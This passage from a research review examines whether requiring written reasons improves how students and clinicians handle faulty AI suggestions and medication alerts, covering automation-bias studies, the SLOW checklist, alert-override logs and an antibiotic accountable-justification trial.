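It also makes the requirement look more worthwhile than it might be at work. Suppose only 5 in 100 suggestions are flawed and requiring a reason still lowers acceptance of the flawed ones by 24 percentage points. The requirement would then prevent about 1.2 bad acceptances per 100 decisions. The median times for selective students suggest that each reason adds about 22 seconds, or 37 minutes per 100 decisions. That might be worthwhile if the bad claim it stops is for thousands of dollars, but not if it is for a taxi fare. The effect could also shrink, because people who rarely find an error may stop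 looking.

The experiment covered only eight decisions in one sitting, so it can't show whether the effect wears off. The researchers didn't judge whether the revised proposals were better. They treated each response as coming from a different student, but couldn't confirm this because the responses were anonymous.

They suggest that the lack of grades may have made the requirement look less effective than it would be in a graded assignment. Grades would give students a reason to write more carefully, but also to have a chatbot write for them. In the two main groups, 59 of the 129 students reported using AI on their first drafts, even though those weren't graded either.

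Some Australian courses already grade this kind of writing. Elkhodr and Gide (2026), in *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy*, promote a decision log in which students record whether they accepted, modified or rejected each AI output and justify the choice. Tao and colleagues report that the justifications run to 50–75 words. A version of Elkhodr and Gide's article on the blog of HERDSA, an Australasian higher education society, recommends grading the quality of the justifications. It reports that 73% of students verified AI outputs systematically when the assignment required verification, but doesn't compare them with students who had no such requirement.

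### Other tests of written reasons

Tao and colleagues knew of only one other empirical study of students justifying their decisions about AI writing suggestions. In it, Alshehri and colleagues (2026) had Saudi learners of English log their prompts, decisions and reasons. The learners' writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But they had also been taught a whole method for working with AI, so the study can't show what the written reasons contributed.

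A programming experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues included a more demanding prompt. Students had to answer three to five short questions about how AI-written code worked before they could use it. An AI scored each answer and gave feedback, and students had up to three attempts, so "ok" would have earned a low score and another try. The researchers compared this and six other techniques for making students engage with the code with just showing them the code and an explanation.

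None of the seven significantly improved how well students later programmed without AI. But each group had only about ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, as the researchers acknowledge. It also measured what students learned, not whether they accepted bad code.

Among the experiments with online participants, the one by Ghosh and colleagues let people choose an answer from a list instead of typing one, so it can't isolate the effect of writing. *AI Watchdog* did isolate it and found no significant benefit. But its participants answered a question attached to a warning, while the students had to defend the decision they were making. A reason tied to the decision may be harder to give without looking at the advice again. The results could also differ because the groups in the chatbot experiment were small, or because the students knew their own proposals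 much better than the online participants knew the Paris hotels they were choosing between.

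## Clinicians given faulty AI advice

The students in the classroom experiment were still learning the subject they wrote about. Clinicians have years of training and practice, and according to Krosnick's theory this ability should make them satisfice less. Someone who expects doctors to use a reasoning prompt well may believe that experts make fewer errors, that they think harder when prompted, or that they resist bad advice. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a radiologist might read scans accurately on her own but still follow wrong advice from an AI, or she might reject that advice without needing a prompt.

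The evidence best supports the claim that very experienced doctors resist bad AI advice somewhat better than their juniors on tasks in their own specialty. It is less clear whether experts make fewer errors in general. A randomized trial of a prompt for doctors found no sign that it made them think harder.

### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether he was white or African-American, and whether the summary indicated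 that he was Muslim.

Without AI advice, neither group was significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. But the summaries stated race openly, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have brought out biases that this wording did not.

Other participants saw advice from one of two versions of the language model GPT-2. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag for risk of violence, or no flag if the model favored medical help.

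The biased model's recommendations swayed both clinicians and non-experts. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion went unmentioned. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. Clinical expertise did not significantly reduce the effect, but this was only partly a test of expertise, because choosing between the police and an ambulance is not strictly a medical decision. Clinicians do face similar decisions, such as whether to call hospital guards.

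The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI suggested it.

| | Recommendation, unbiased AI | Recommendation, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With flags, neither group treated African-American or Muslim men significantly differently, even when the AI was biased. For non-experts, this may be because flags from either model had little influence on them. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's, as people hope experts will. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. But in a rough comparison of the two published odds ratios, the difference is borderline significant (p ≈ .05), so it may be due to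 chance.

The flags required nothing from the user. They gave nearly the same information as the recommendations, since the instructions already linked violence to calling the police, but they left the participant to draw the conclusion. In the finance office, an equivalent label would read "possible duplicate" instead of "refuse". The clerk would have no box to fill with "ok", but she might also ignore a correct label. The hotline experiment can't show how often that would happen because its cases had no correct answers.

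### Experience and wrong advice

Reading mammograms is a fairer test of expertise, because radiologists train for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

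| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

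Senior radiologists may have been more willing to overrule the AI, or they may just have been better at reading those 12 mammograms. These percentages can't fully separate the two explanations because they don't include how each group would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

Training in how AI goes wrong does not fully protect doctors from faulty advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

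The physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group must have been right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include some people who never saw the bad advice.

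Part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. Everyone in the comparison group had correct suggestions available, and the trial had no group without AI, so nobody knows how these physicians would have scored unaided. Other research suggests that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

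In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants had to set out much of their reasoning, in more detail than most reason boxes would require, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Doctors can evidently write down evidence for and against a diagnosis and still be misled. They might have done even worse without having to write out their reasoning, but the trial cannot show this because everyone had to do it.

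Experts may be better at noticing advice that contradicts them than advice that is wrong. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more and accepted them more often when the recommendations matched their own judgment. This habit protects psychologists from faulty advice when their own judgment is sound, but if they make the same mistake as the AI, the agreement will reassure them.

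### A checklist meant to slow doctors down

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested whether a prompt improves doctors' thinking when no AI is involved. Their tool, SLOW, is a set of reminders to consider whether you are sure, what you should look for or might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Medical professionals solved ten short online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half of them had to complete an on-screen SLOW checklist after each case before continuing.

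The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct answers out of ten and the control group 3.1. The trial ended with fewer than half of the 168 planned participants, and O'Sullivan and Schofield warn that it may have been too small to detect a difference. But the confidence interval, from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the checklist to 0.45 more, excludes the benefit they had hoped for, one extra correct answer in ten.

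The checklist did not clearly slow participants down. The checklist group took about 25 minutes and the control group about 23, a difference of 11 seconds per case that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the checklist to reach the next question. The researchers had also put a running clock on the screen to create time pressure, which may have worked against a checklist meant to slow people down.

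Many recruits behaved like careless survey respondents. About three-quarters of the 300 gave no usable answers (the paper variously gives the number remaining as 74, 76 and 78). Most of those excluded answered one or two questions and quit. Others rushed through the cases and typed single words or nonsense. The checklist probably did not cause this, because the software assigned people evenly and each group finished with 37.

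Recruitment may explain more of the carelessness than profession does, because a doctor who clicks an anonymous link on Facebook is in much the same position as any other survey respondent, regardless of medical knowledge. O'Sullivan and Schofield advertised partly on social media and could not confirm that every participant was a doctor. Adam and colleagues recruited clinicians by emailing hospital staff, and non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. They deleted 15 duplicate responses from clinicians and 2,347 from non-experts.

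The trial found no difference in error rates between grades of doctor, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. All but one of the participants got the wrong answer to the base-rate case, in which the right answer depends on how common a condition is. In the Nairobi experiment, an incentive worth a month's income did not improve answers to a similar problem about mammograms, so a reminder to think again probably had little chance of helping.

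The researchers also interviewed 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital, who thought aloud as they solved the cases. Fifteen used SLOW, which looked much better in these interviews than in the online trial. People rarely changed their minds, but did so slightly more often with the tool. Some returned to the start of a case and reconsidered what kind of problem it was. Being asked about the opposite led many to add precautions to their plans, so that a patient would be safer even if the diagnosis was wrong. The online trial counted correct answers, so it might have missed that benefit.

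However, doctors who think aloud in front of a researcher are already explaining their reasoning to someone. O'Sullivan and Schofield note that saying a thought aloud may itself make it more deliberate. Skipping a step is also more awkward in front of an interviewer than on a web page. The gap between the two results suggests that SLOW can prompt doctors to reconsider when someone is listening, but not that it will when they use the checklist alone.

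Three cognitive forcing designs also failed in an experiment on psychiatric decisions where an AI gave biased advice. Vejandla and colleagues published the experiment as *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* in Scientific Reports in 2026. According to *AI Watchdog*, the designs failed particularly among participants low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern reported in *To Trust or to Think*. But *AI Watchdog* doesn't mention whether the participants were clinicians or what the designs made them do, so its citation is evidence against forcing in general rather than evidence about experts.

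### Ophthalmologists on writing justifications

Doctors who use an AI every day have practical objections to such prompts. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied eye specialists who screen diabetes patients for retinal damage at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. An AI system marks bleeding and tiny bulges in blood vessels, two signs of damage, and labels each image green, yellow or red.

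The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them work with real patients. When every image was green, meaning the AI had found nothing, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. One doctor who said the colors didn't matter to him made an exception for patients whose images were all green.

Their behavior is an understandable trade-off, because many patients have nothing wrong with their retinas. But a green label means only that the system found neither of the two signs it looks for. One doctor recalled that it had given a green label to an image with a large tumor, which it was not designed to detect.

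Bach and colleagues then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The prototype hid the AI's findings until the doctor had entered her own assessment. If she reported an abnormality, she had to write a justification before seeing the AI's result. If she reported no abnormality but the AI had found one, the prototype showed her the AI's finding so that she could reconsider.

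Six ophthalmologists imagined working with the tool. Three didn't think their diagnoses could become more accurate, and the other three expected to be more accurate but slower. All six worried about the time the written justification would take. It would also largely repeat what they already wrote in the patient's record, so a conscientious doctor might well paste in the same sentence. A manager who found that sentence in both places could wrongly conclude that the doctor was just filling in the box, when she had already thought the case through and written down her reasoning in the record.

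The prototype also prompted doctors for a reason only when they found possible disease, so reporting a healthy eye took less effort. On a doubtful image late in the day, this would encourage doctors to call the eye healthy, though it seems unlikely that a specialist would overlook obvious bleeding to avoid typing a sentence.

Most of the doctors preferred the measure that involved no writing and showed them a finding they had missed. Several still felt that the AI would be "fact-checking" them. One compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive, because he didn't consider the system competent to correct him. All six thought the measures could help inexperienced screeners learn, but one doubted that they would change much for colleagues "as obdurate as we are". If he is right, expertise could make people less responsive to a prompt, even though they have more knowledge to draw on when they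 do respond.

These are opinions about a demonstration, and the researchers did not measure anyone's accuracy. Bach and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read X-rays. Those who entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. They took no longer, which should slightly ease the worry about time. Lower agreement is an improvement only if the radiologists rejected the AI's mistakes rather than its correct findings, and Bach and colleagues don't say which they rejected.

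### Cases without patients

The experiments on hotline calls, planted errors and the SLOW checklist used invented patients, so wrong answers harmed nobody and no participant had to justify a missed diagnosis to a family or a court. By Krosnick's theory, doctors should take more care with real patients, so these experiments may exaggerate how easily bad advice misleads them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial with real patients. Researchers checked whether doctors were copying assessments from a chatbot called PreA by comparing clinical notes from consultations with and without its help. A statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

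This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that doctors resist bad advice. If the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look much the same whether or not they followed it. To find out whether doctors catch its mistakes, researchers would need to know when it was wrong, and they can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care as they can in a written case.

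Written cases also remove the pressure of waiting patients. Qazi and colleagues allowed 12 and a half minutes per case. The ophthalmologists in Aalborg have to finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images, while the patient waits in the hospital, and one of them said that "efficiency is king". Doctors have more reason to check the AI when the patient is real, but they have less time to do it as the number of patients grows.

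## Doctors made to give a reason for overriding a medication alert

Doctors treating patients have answered required reasoning prompts in their prescribing software for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and sometimes test results. If it finds two drugs that interact, or a dose outside the usual range, it shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. If she overrides it, many systems require a reason, which she picks from a menu or types into a box.

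Medication alert systems mostly follow fixed rules and involve no AI, but they are useful here because they have asked working professionals for reasons millions of times. The doctor decides before the alert appears, so her main risk is ignoring a good warning, while the claims clerk's is following bad advice.

Hospitals collect override reasons for purposes besides making doctors think. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists other common purposes: to have a record in case of a malpractice claim, to save the pharmacist a phone call, and to find out which alerts need fixing.

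### What doctors entered

In two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts (95.2%) between June 2015 and December 2017. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted the reasons. Doctors had to choose an item from a menu, but the menu included "No Overridden Reason Selected", so they could meet the requirement without giving a reason. They chose that item for 37.7% of overridden alerts and "Physician Approved Override", which describes the override without explaining it, for another 43.4%.

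A text box followed the menu, and doctors used it for only 13,461 overrides (0.3%). In 9,158 of these entries (68%), they typed meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The paper reports 4,376 meaningful entries, or about one per thousand overrides. The two groups add up to 73 more than the total, but the discrepancy is too small to affect this rate.

Nearly all the doctors left the box blank, so the 68% doesn't estimate how often doctors write nonsense when they are required to write. It is odd that anyone typed "CCCC" when the box could be skipped. Perhaps some doctors thought they had to type something to continue.

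A compulsory text box produced few useful reasons at six US medical centers for veterans. According to *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007), prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode an alert about a critical interaction, and the pharmacist received it with the order. 53% of the reasons were blank, possibly because the software accepted a space or the enter key as an answer. Reviewers judged only 20% useful to a pharmacist, but they were strict. They rejected "patient has been taking combination" unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it.

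A menu of override reasons keeps users from typing gibberish, but they can still choose at random. Wright and colleagues collected 2.8 million overrides of drug interaction alerts from ten US sites. Two sites required a reason, and at the others the share of overrides with a reason ranged from 8% to 82%. Users chose reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times, or for about 4% of the reasons given. The share of careless choices is probably higher, because a random click on a plausible reason looks the same as a considered one.

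### Bad reasons and bad decisions

Researchers have to read the patient's record to distinguish a badly stated reason from a bad decision to override. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* for 496 overrides of alerts about potentially serious drug interactions in US primary care. Prescribers had to choose a reason from a menu, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). They chose "other" for 19.7% of overrides but typed an explanation for only 3.6%.

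Prescribers promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, and the records showed that they did so in 43 (35.5%). Some monitoring may have been recorded elsewhere, but many of these promises were probably empty. By contrast, when prescribers chose "other" and left the text box blank, the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of 80 cases. A manager who read only the override log would have thought better of the prescribers who promised to monitor than of those who left the box blank.

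Slight and colleagues judged 158 of the 496 overrides (31.9%) inappropriate, slightly less than the "over one third" stated in the paper. The overrides came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so this rate is probably too high for prescribers in general. The judgment also depended partly on the reason chosen. Overrides marked "other" or "already tolerated" went to a detailed review of the records, and the published counts imply that none of them were judged inappropriate. In at least 146 of the inappropriate overrides, the prescriber promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. The study therefore can't show whether prescribers who leave the reason blank make worse decisions.

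There is some evidence that doctors satisfice when they must give a reason for overriding a medication alert. *The frequency of inappropriate nonformulary medication alert overrides in the inpatient setting* examined 206 overrides of alerts about drugs outside a hospital's approved list. Overrides with a blank reason were more likely to be inappropriate. But these alerts are about which drugs the hospital prefers, and a doctor might take more care over an alert about a dangerous interaction.

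*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the alerts and some from the criteria used to judge appropriateness. Researchers typically assessed whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and then checked it against guidelines and the patient's record, so the figures combine the quality of the reason with the quality of the decision.

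Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

In the Saudi hospitals, two clinical pharmacists reviewed patients' records for 307 overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, although 80% of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the figure to about 87%, but this estimate depends heavily on just 37 duplicate-drug alerts. The doctors' decisions were much better than the reasons they gave. Allergy alerts were a worrying exception, as the pharmacists judged only 62% of overrides appropriate for known drug allergies and 43% for newly recorded ones.

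### Seniority and severity

Krosnick's theory predicts that people satisfice less when they have more ability and more at stake. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough test of this from an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order, and doctors did not have to respond or give a reason.

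| Group | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|
| Residents (doctors in training) | 64.2% |
| Fellows | 61.1% |
| Faculty | 55.9% |
| Most severely ill patients | 57.1% |
| Least severely ill patients | 68.6% |

(The paper's text gives 63.5% for the least ill patients, but the counts support 68.6%.) Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the type of alert and drug. Satisficing theory predicts both patterns if overriding is a sign of low effort. But sicker patients may trigger more relevant alerts, and faculty received only 1,691 of the 102,887 alerts, perhaps in unusual cases.

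Seniority looks less helpful in the records that Slight and colleagues reviewed. The records supported the stated reason for 47% of staff physicians' appropriate overrides and 83% of nurses'. This comparison doesn't adjust for the reasons each group chose, and some reasons, such as "already tolerated", required no further action.

An override rate doesn't show how carefully doctors considered an alert, because a doctor may think a warning through and reject it, or cancel an order without thinking because a warning appeared. The rate is also an unreliable measure of what doctors did. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed patients' records in the same emergency department and found that doctors often removed an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. Doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts recorded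 as heeded in the computer log.

On hospital ward rounds, a senior doctor often chooses a drug while a junior enters the order, so the junior may have to give a reason for someone else's decision. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, from an English hospital, found that senior doctors were often unaware of the alerts. Some of the Saudi entries, such as "allowed by doctor", read as if they were written by someone entering another doctor's order.

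### Careless doctors or irrelevant alerts

"CCCC" and the broken promises to monitor could be evidence that doctors satisfice just as survey respondents do, but a doctor might reply that most of the alerts don't deserve a better answer. In the Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. A doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes another system that warned about two blood thinners prescribed within 14 days of each other, even if the patient never took them together.

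If doctors are just trying to get past the screen, they would probably override the rare alert that matters about as often as any other, whereas if they are sensibly ignoring irrelevant alerts, they would probably stop for it. Park and colleagues had three clinicians judge whether each of 382 alerts was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor heeded it | Unclear |
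|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors didn't ignore every alert, but they overrode 54% of the relevant ones as well as 96% of the irrelevant ones. They also showed overreliance by heeding eight irrelevant alerts.

This is weaker evidence of doctors' discernment than it looks. The researchers counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had actually helped the doctor prescribe, so alerts that doctors heeded were more likely to qualify. They also chose types of alert that doctors frequently overrode. The reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate on relevance and fair on the doctors' responses.

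The table also shows why a high rate of appropriate overrides is weak evidence that doctors thought about the alerts. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about all 354 irrelevant alerts, or 92.7% of the total. When nearly every alert is irrelevant, careless and discerning doctors get almost the same score, and they can be distinguished only by their responses to the few relevant alerts.

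Making alerts more relevant may not be enough to stop doctors from giving empty reasons. The primary care system that Slight and colleagues studied had been revised for years to remove false alarms, and prescribers accepted 40% of its interaction alerts, compared with about 3% in the Saudi hospitals. Yet the prescribers who overrode the most alerts still dismissed many warnings about dangerous combinations and often failed to do the monitoring they had promised. However, these prescribers may also be the least careful.

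A better test would be to randomly remove irrelevant alerts for some doctors and compare how both groups handled the same important ones. Researchers would need to record the doctors' decisions, response times and reasons, and check the patients' records for any promised follow-up. If doctors with fewer alerts caught more of the important ones, irrelevant alerts would be a large part of the problem. If they didn't, the sceptic's explanation would look stronger.

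### Repetition and habit

Both explanations may be true of the same doctor at different times. A doctor may at first sensibly ignore alerts because hundreds of them have been useless, then ignore useful ones out of habit. This is one form of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop responding to any of them. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that over 18 months at the Seoul hospital, overrides rose most among doctors who received the most alerts.

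Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, timed 1,152 doctors in Singapore as they responded to a new alert. It concerned urinary catheters rather than drugs, and prompted doctors to consider whether a patient who had had one for a long time still needed it. Doctors could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. They dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and responded to 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.4 seconds the 60th time. Interns and senior specialists had similar response times.

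The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, *H*, and updated it after every alert:

new *H* = old *H* + α × (*a* − old *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, a doctor's score goes from 0 to 0.1 after one dismissal and 0.19 after two. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers allowed for stable differences between doctors.

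That is consistent with habit, but it would also happen if the doctors had good reasons. Each patient triggered more than 30 alerts on average, and a patient who needs a catheter at nine o'clock probably still needs it at ten. Doctors don't need to reread a message they have already read, so faster responses don't prove carelessness.

However, giving a reason would have stopped the alert for that patient, while a dismissed alert was certain to come back. A doctor saw the alert about eight times per patient on average. A doctor trying to save effort might well have given a reason the first time, so the repeated dismissals look more like habit than strategy. Some doctors may also have left the question to a colleague, particularly during ward rounds, when nearly half the alerts appeared.

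### Better menus and a more useful alert

Changing the override form can improve the reasons prescribers give. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested two versions of an alert with 20 prescribers in a simulation, one with a text box and one with a menu of reasons. With the menu, the number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three per prescriber, and prescribers rated that version as more efficient. But that version also changed when and where the form appeared, and a menu written by experts makes it easy to choose an appropriate reason without having thought of one. The study did not measure whether people prescribed more safely.

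Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" item and tailoring the menu to each type of alert. Tailoring would prevent answers like "Patient is NOT pregnant" for a drug interaction. But without the "no reason" item, many doctors who don't want to explain themselves might falsely promise to monitor the patient, since they would still have to click something.

A more specific alert seems to get better reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial in 15 US primary care clinics. The alert recommended a particular drug and dose for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement. They also typed 98 comments, many of them specific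 and clinical, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning the patient had reacted badly to that type of drug. But one doctor typed "x", and another asked in capital letters to eliminate the alert because it stopped them from starting a visit.

Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, and they did so 14.6% of the time. In 18 of those 182 cases, they postponed it again at a later visit, possibly to avoid the reason box.

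Despite all the overrides, the alert changed what doctors did. Doctors who saw it ordered treatment in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who never saw it. Blood pressure also fell more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Doctors placed many of these orders outside the alert, so a doctor could override it, think about the patient, and then do roughly what it recommended. The trial can't separate the effect of having to give a reason from that of the advice itself, because the comparison group had neither.

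The alert also made it easy to accept the recommended order, which was already ticked. In four cases, a patient later told the doctor about a drug on their list that the doctor had apparently ordered by mistake.

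## Doctors made to write a justification that colleagues can read

A doctor who types "CCCC" to get past a medication alert can usually assume that no colleague will see it. When a prompt asks for an accountable justification, the software copies the doctor's reason into the patient's record, where other clinicians can read it. In a large trial, this kind of prompt clearly reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, but doctors who faced similar prompts in other studies wrote very little.

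### The antibiotic trial

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, even though viruses cause most cases and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Earlier attempts to change this, such as educating doctors or paying them to follow guidelines, had generally cut prescribing by only about 10%. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried appealing to doctors' reputations instead. Their 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

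*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, describes the prompt. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a cold, for example, an alert summarized the guideline against it. If she still wanted to prescribe, the alert prompted her to tick a box and write her reason in her own words, with no menu to choose from. It also included a notice that other clinicians would be able to see the reason. The reason appeared in the record as an "antibiotic justification note", according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2016), where some of the researchers worked.

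A doctor could leave the box empty and still prescribe, but the record would then read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she canceled the order, she didn't have to write anything, and that sentence didn't appear.

The trial also tested two other interventions. "Suggested alternatives" showed doctors a list of other treatments, and "peer comparison" sent them regular emails about their prescribing. Doctors outside the best 10% got emails with the subject line "You are not a top performer", which told them they were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned each practice one of the eight possible combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three. About half the practices had the justification prompt, and the other two interventions were about equally common in practices with and without it, so the researchers could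 estimate its separate effect.

The table shows the estimated share of visits at which doctors prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. The last two columns come from a follow-up study that used a slightly different statistical model, so its starting figures don't quite match those for month 18.

| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
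| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points with the justification prompt and by 11 points in the control group, so the prompt accounts for about 7 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Most of the fall would probably have happened without the prompt. Doctors in the control group had also taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were studying them.

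The list of alternatives also interrupted doctors but didn't ask them for a reason, and its effect of 5 points was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that a pop-up works less well without a required justification, because the estimates for the two prompts are close and both uncertain. Peer comparison had a significant effect of about 5 points and did not require doctors to write anything.

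Some of the improvement could be unreal. The alert depended on the diagnosis, and the main analysis left out visits where the doctor had also recorded a possible bacterial infection. A doctor could therefore avoid explaining a prescription by recording pneumonia instead of bronchitis, and the visit would not be counted. The participants were also volunteers (72% of eligible clinicians enrolled), who may have cared more than most about prescribing well.

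An earlier pilot at one large practice, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of the interventions on these prescriptions. Prescribing fell substantially among all participating clinicians, including the control group, but not among doctors who had declined to take part. The volunteers may have been keener to improve, or joining a study may have made them feel watched.

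### After the prompts stopped

The follow-up tracked the same clinicians for a year after the prompts and emails ended. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, gives the results in the last two columns of the table. The gap between the justification and control groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. About two-thirds of the change came from the justification group prescribing more, and the rest came from the control group continuing to improve.

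The prompt seems to have worked only while doctors could see it. If it had taught them something about colds, or got them into the habit of thinking before they prescribed, we would expect more of the effect to last. But the effect didn't fade over 18 months of use. The experiments with online participants and students were much shorter and couldn't test this.

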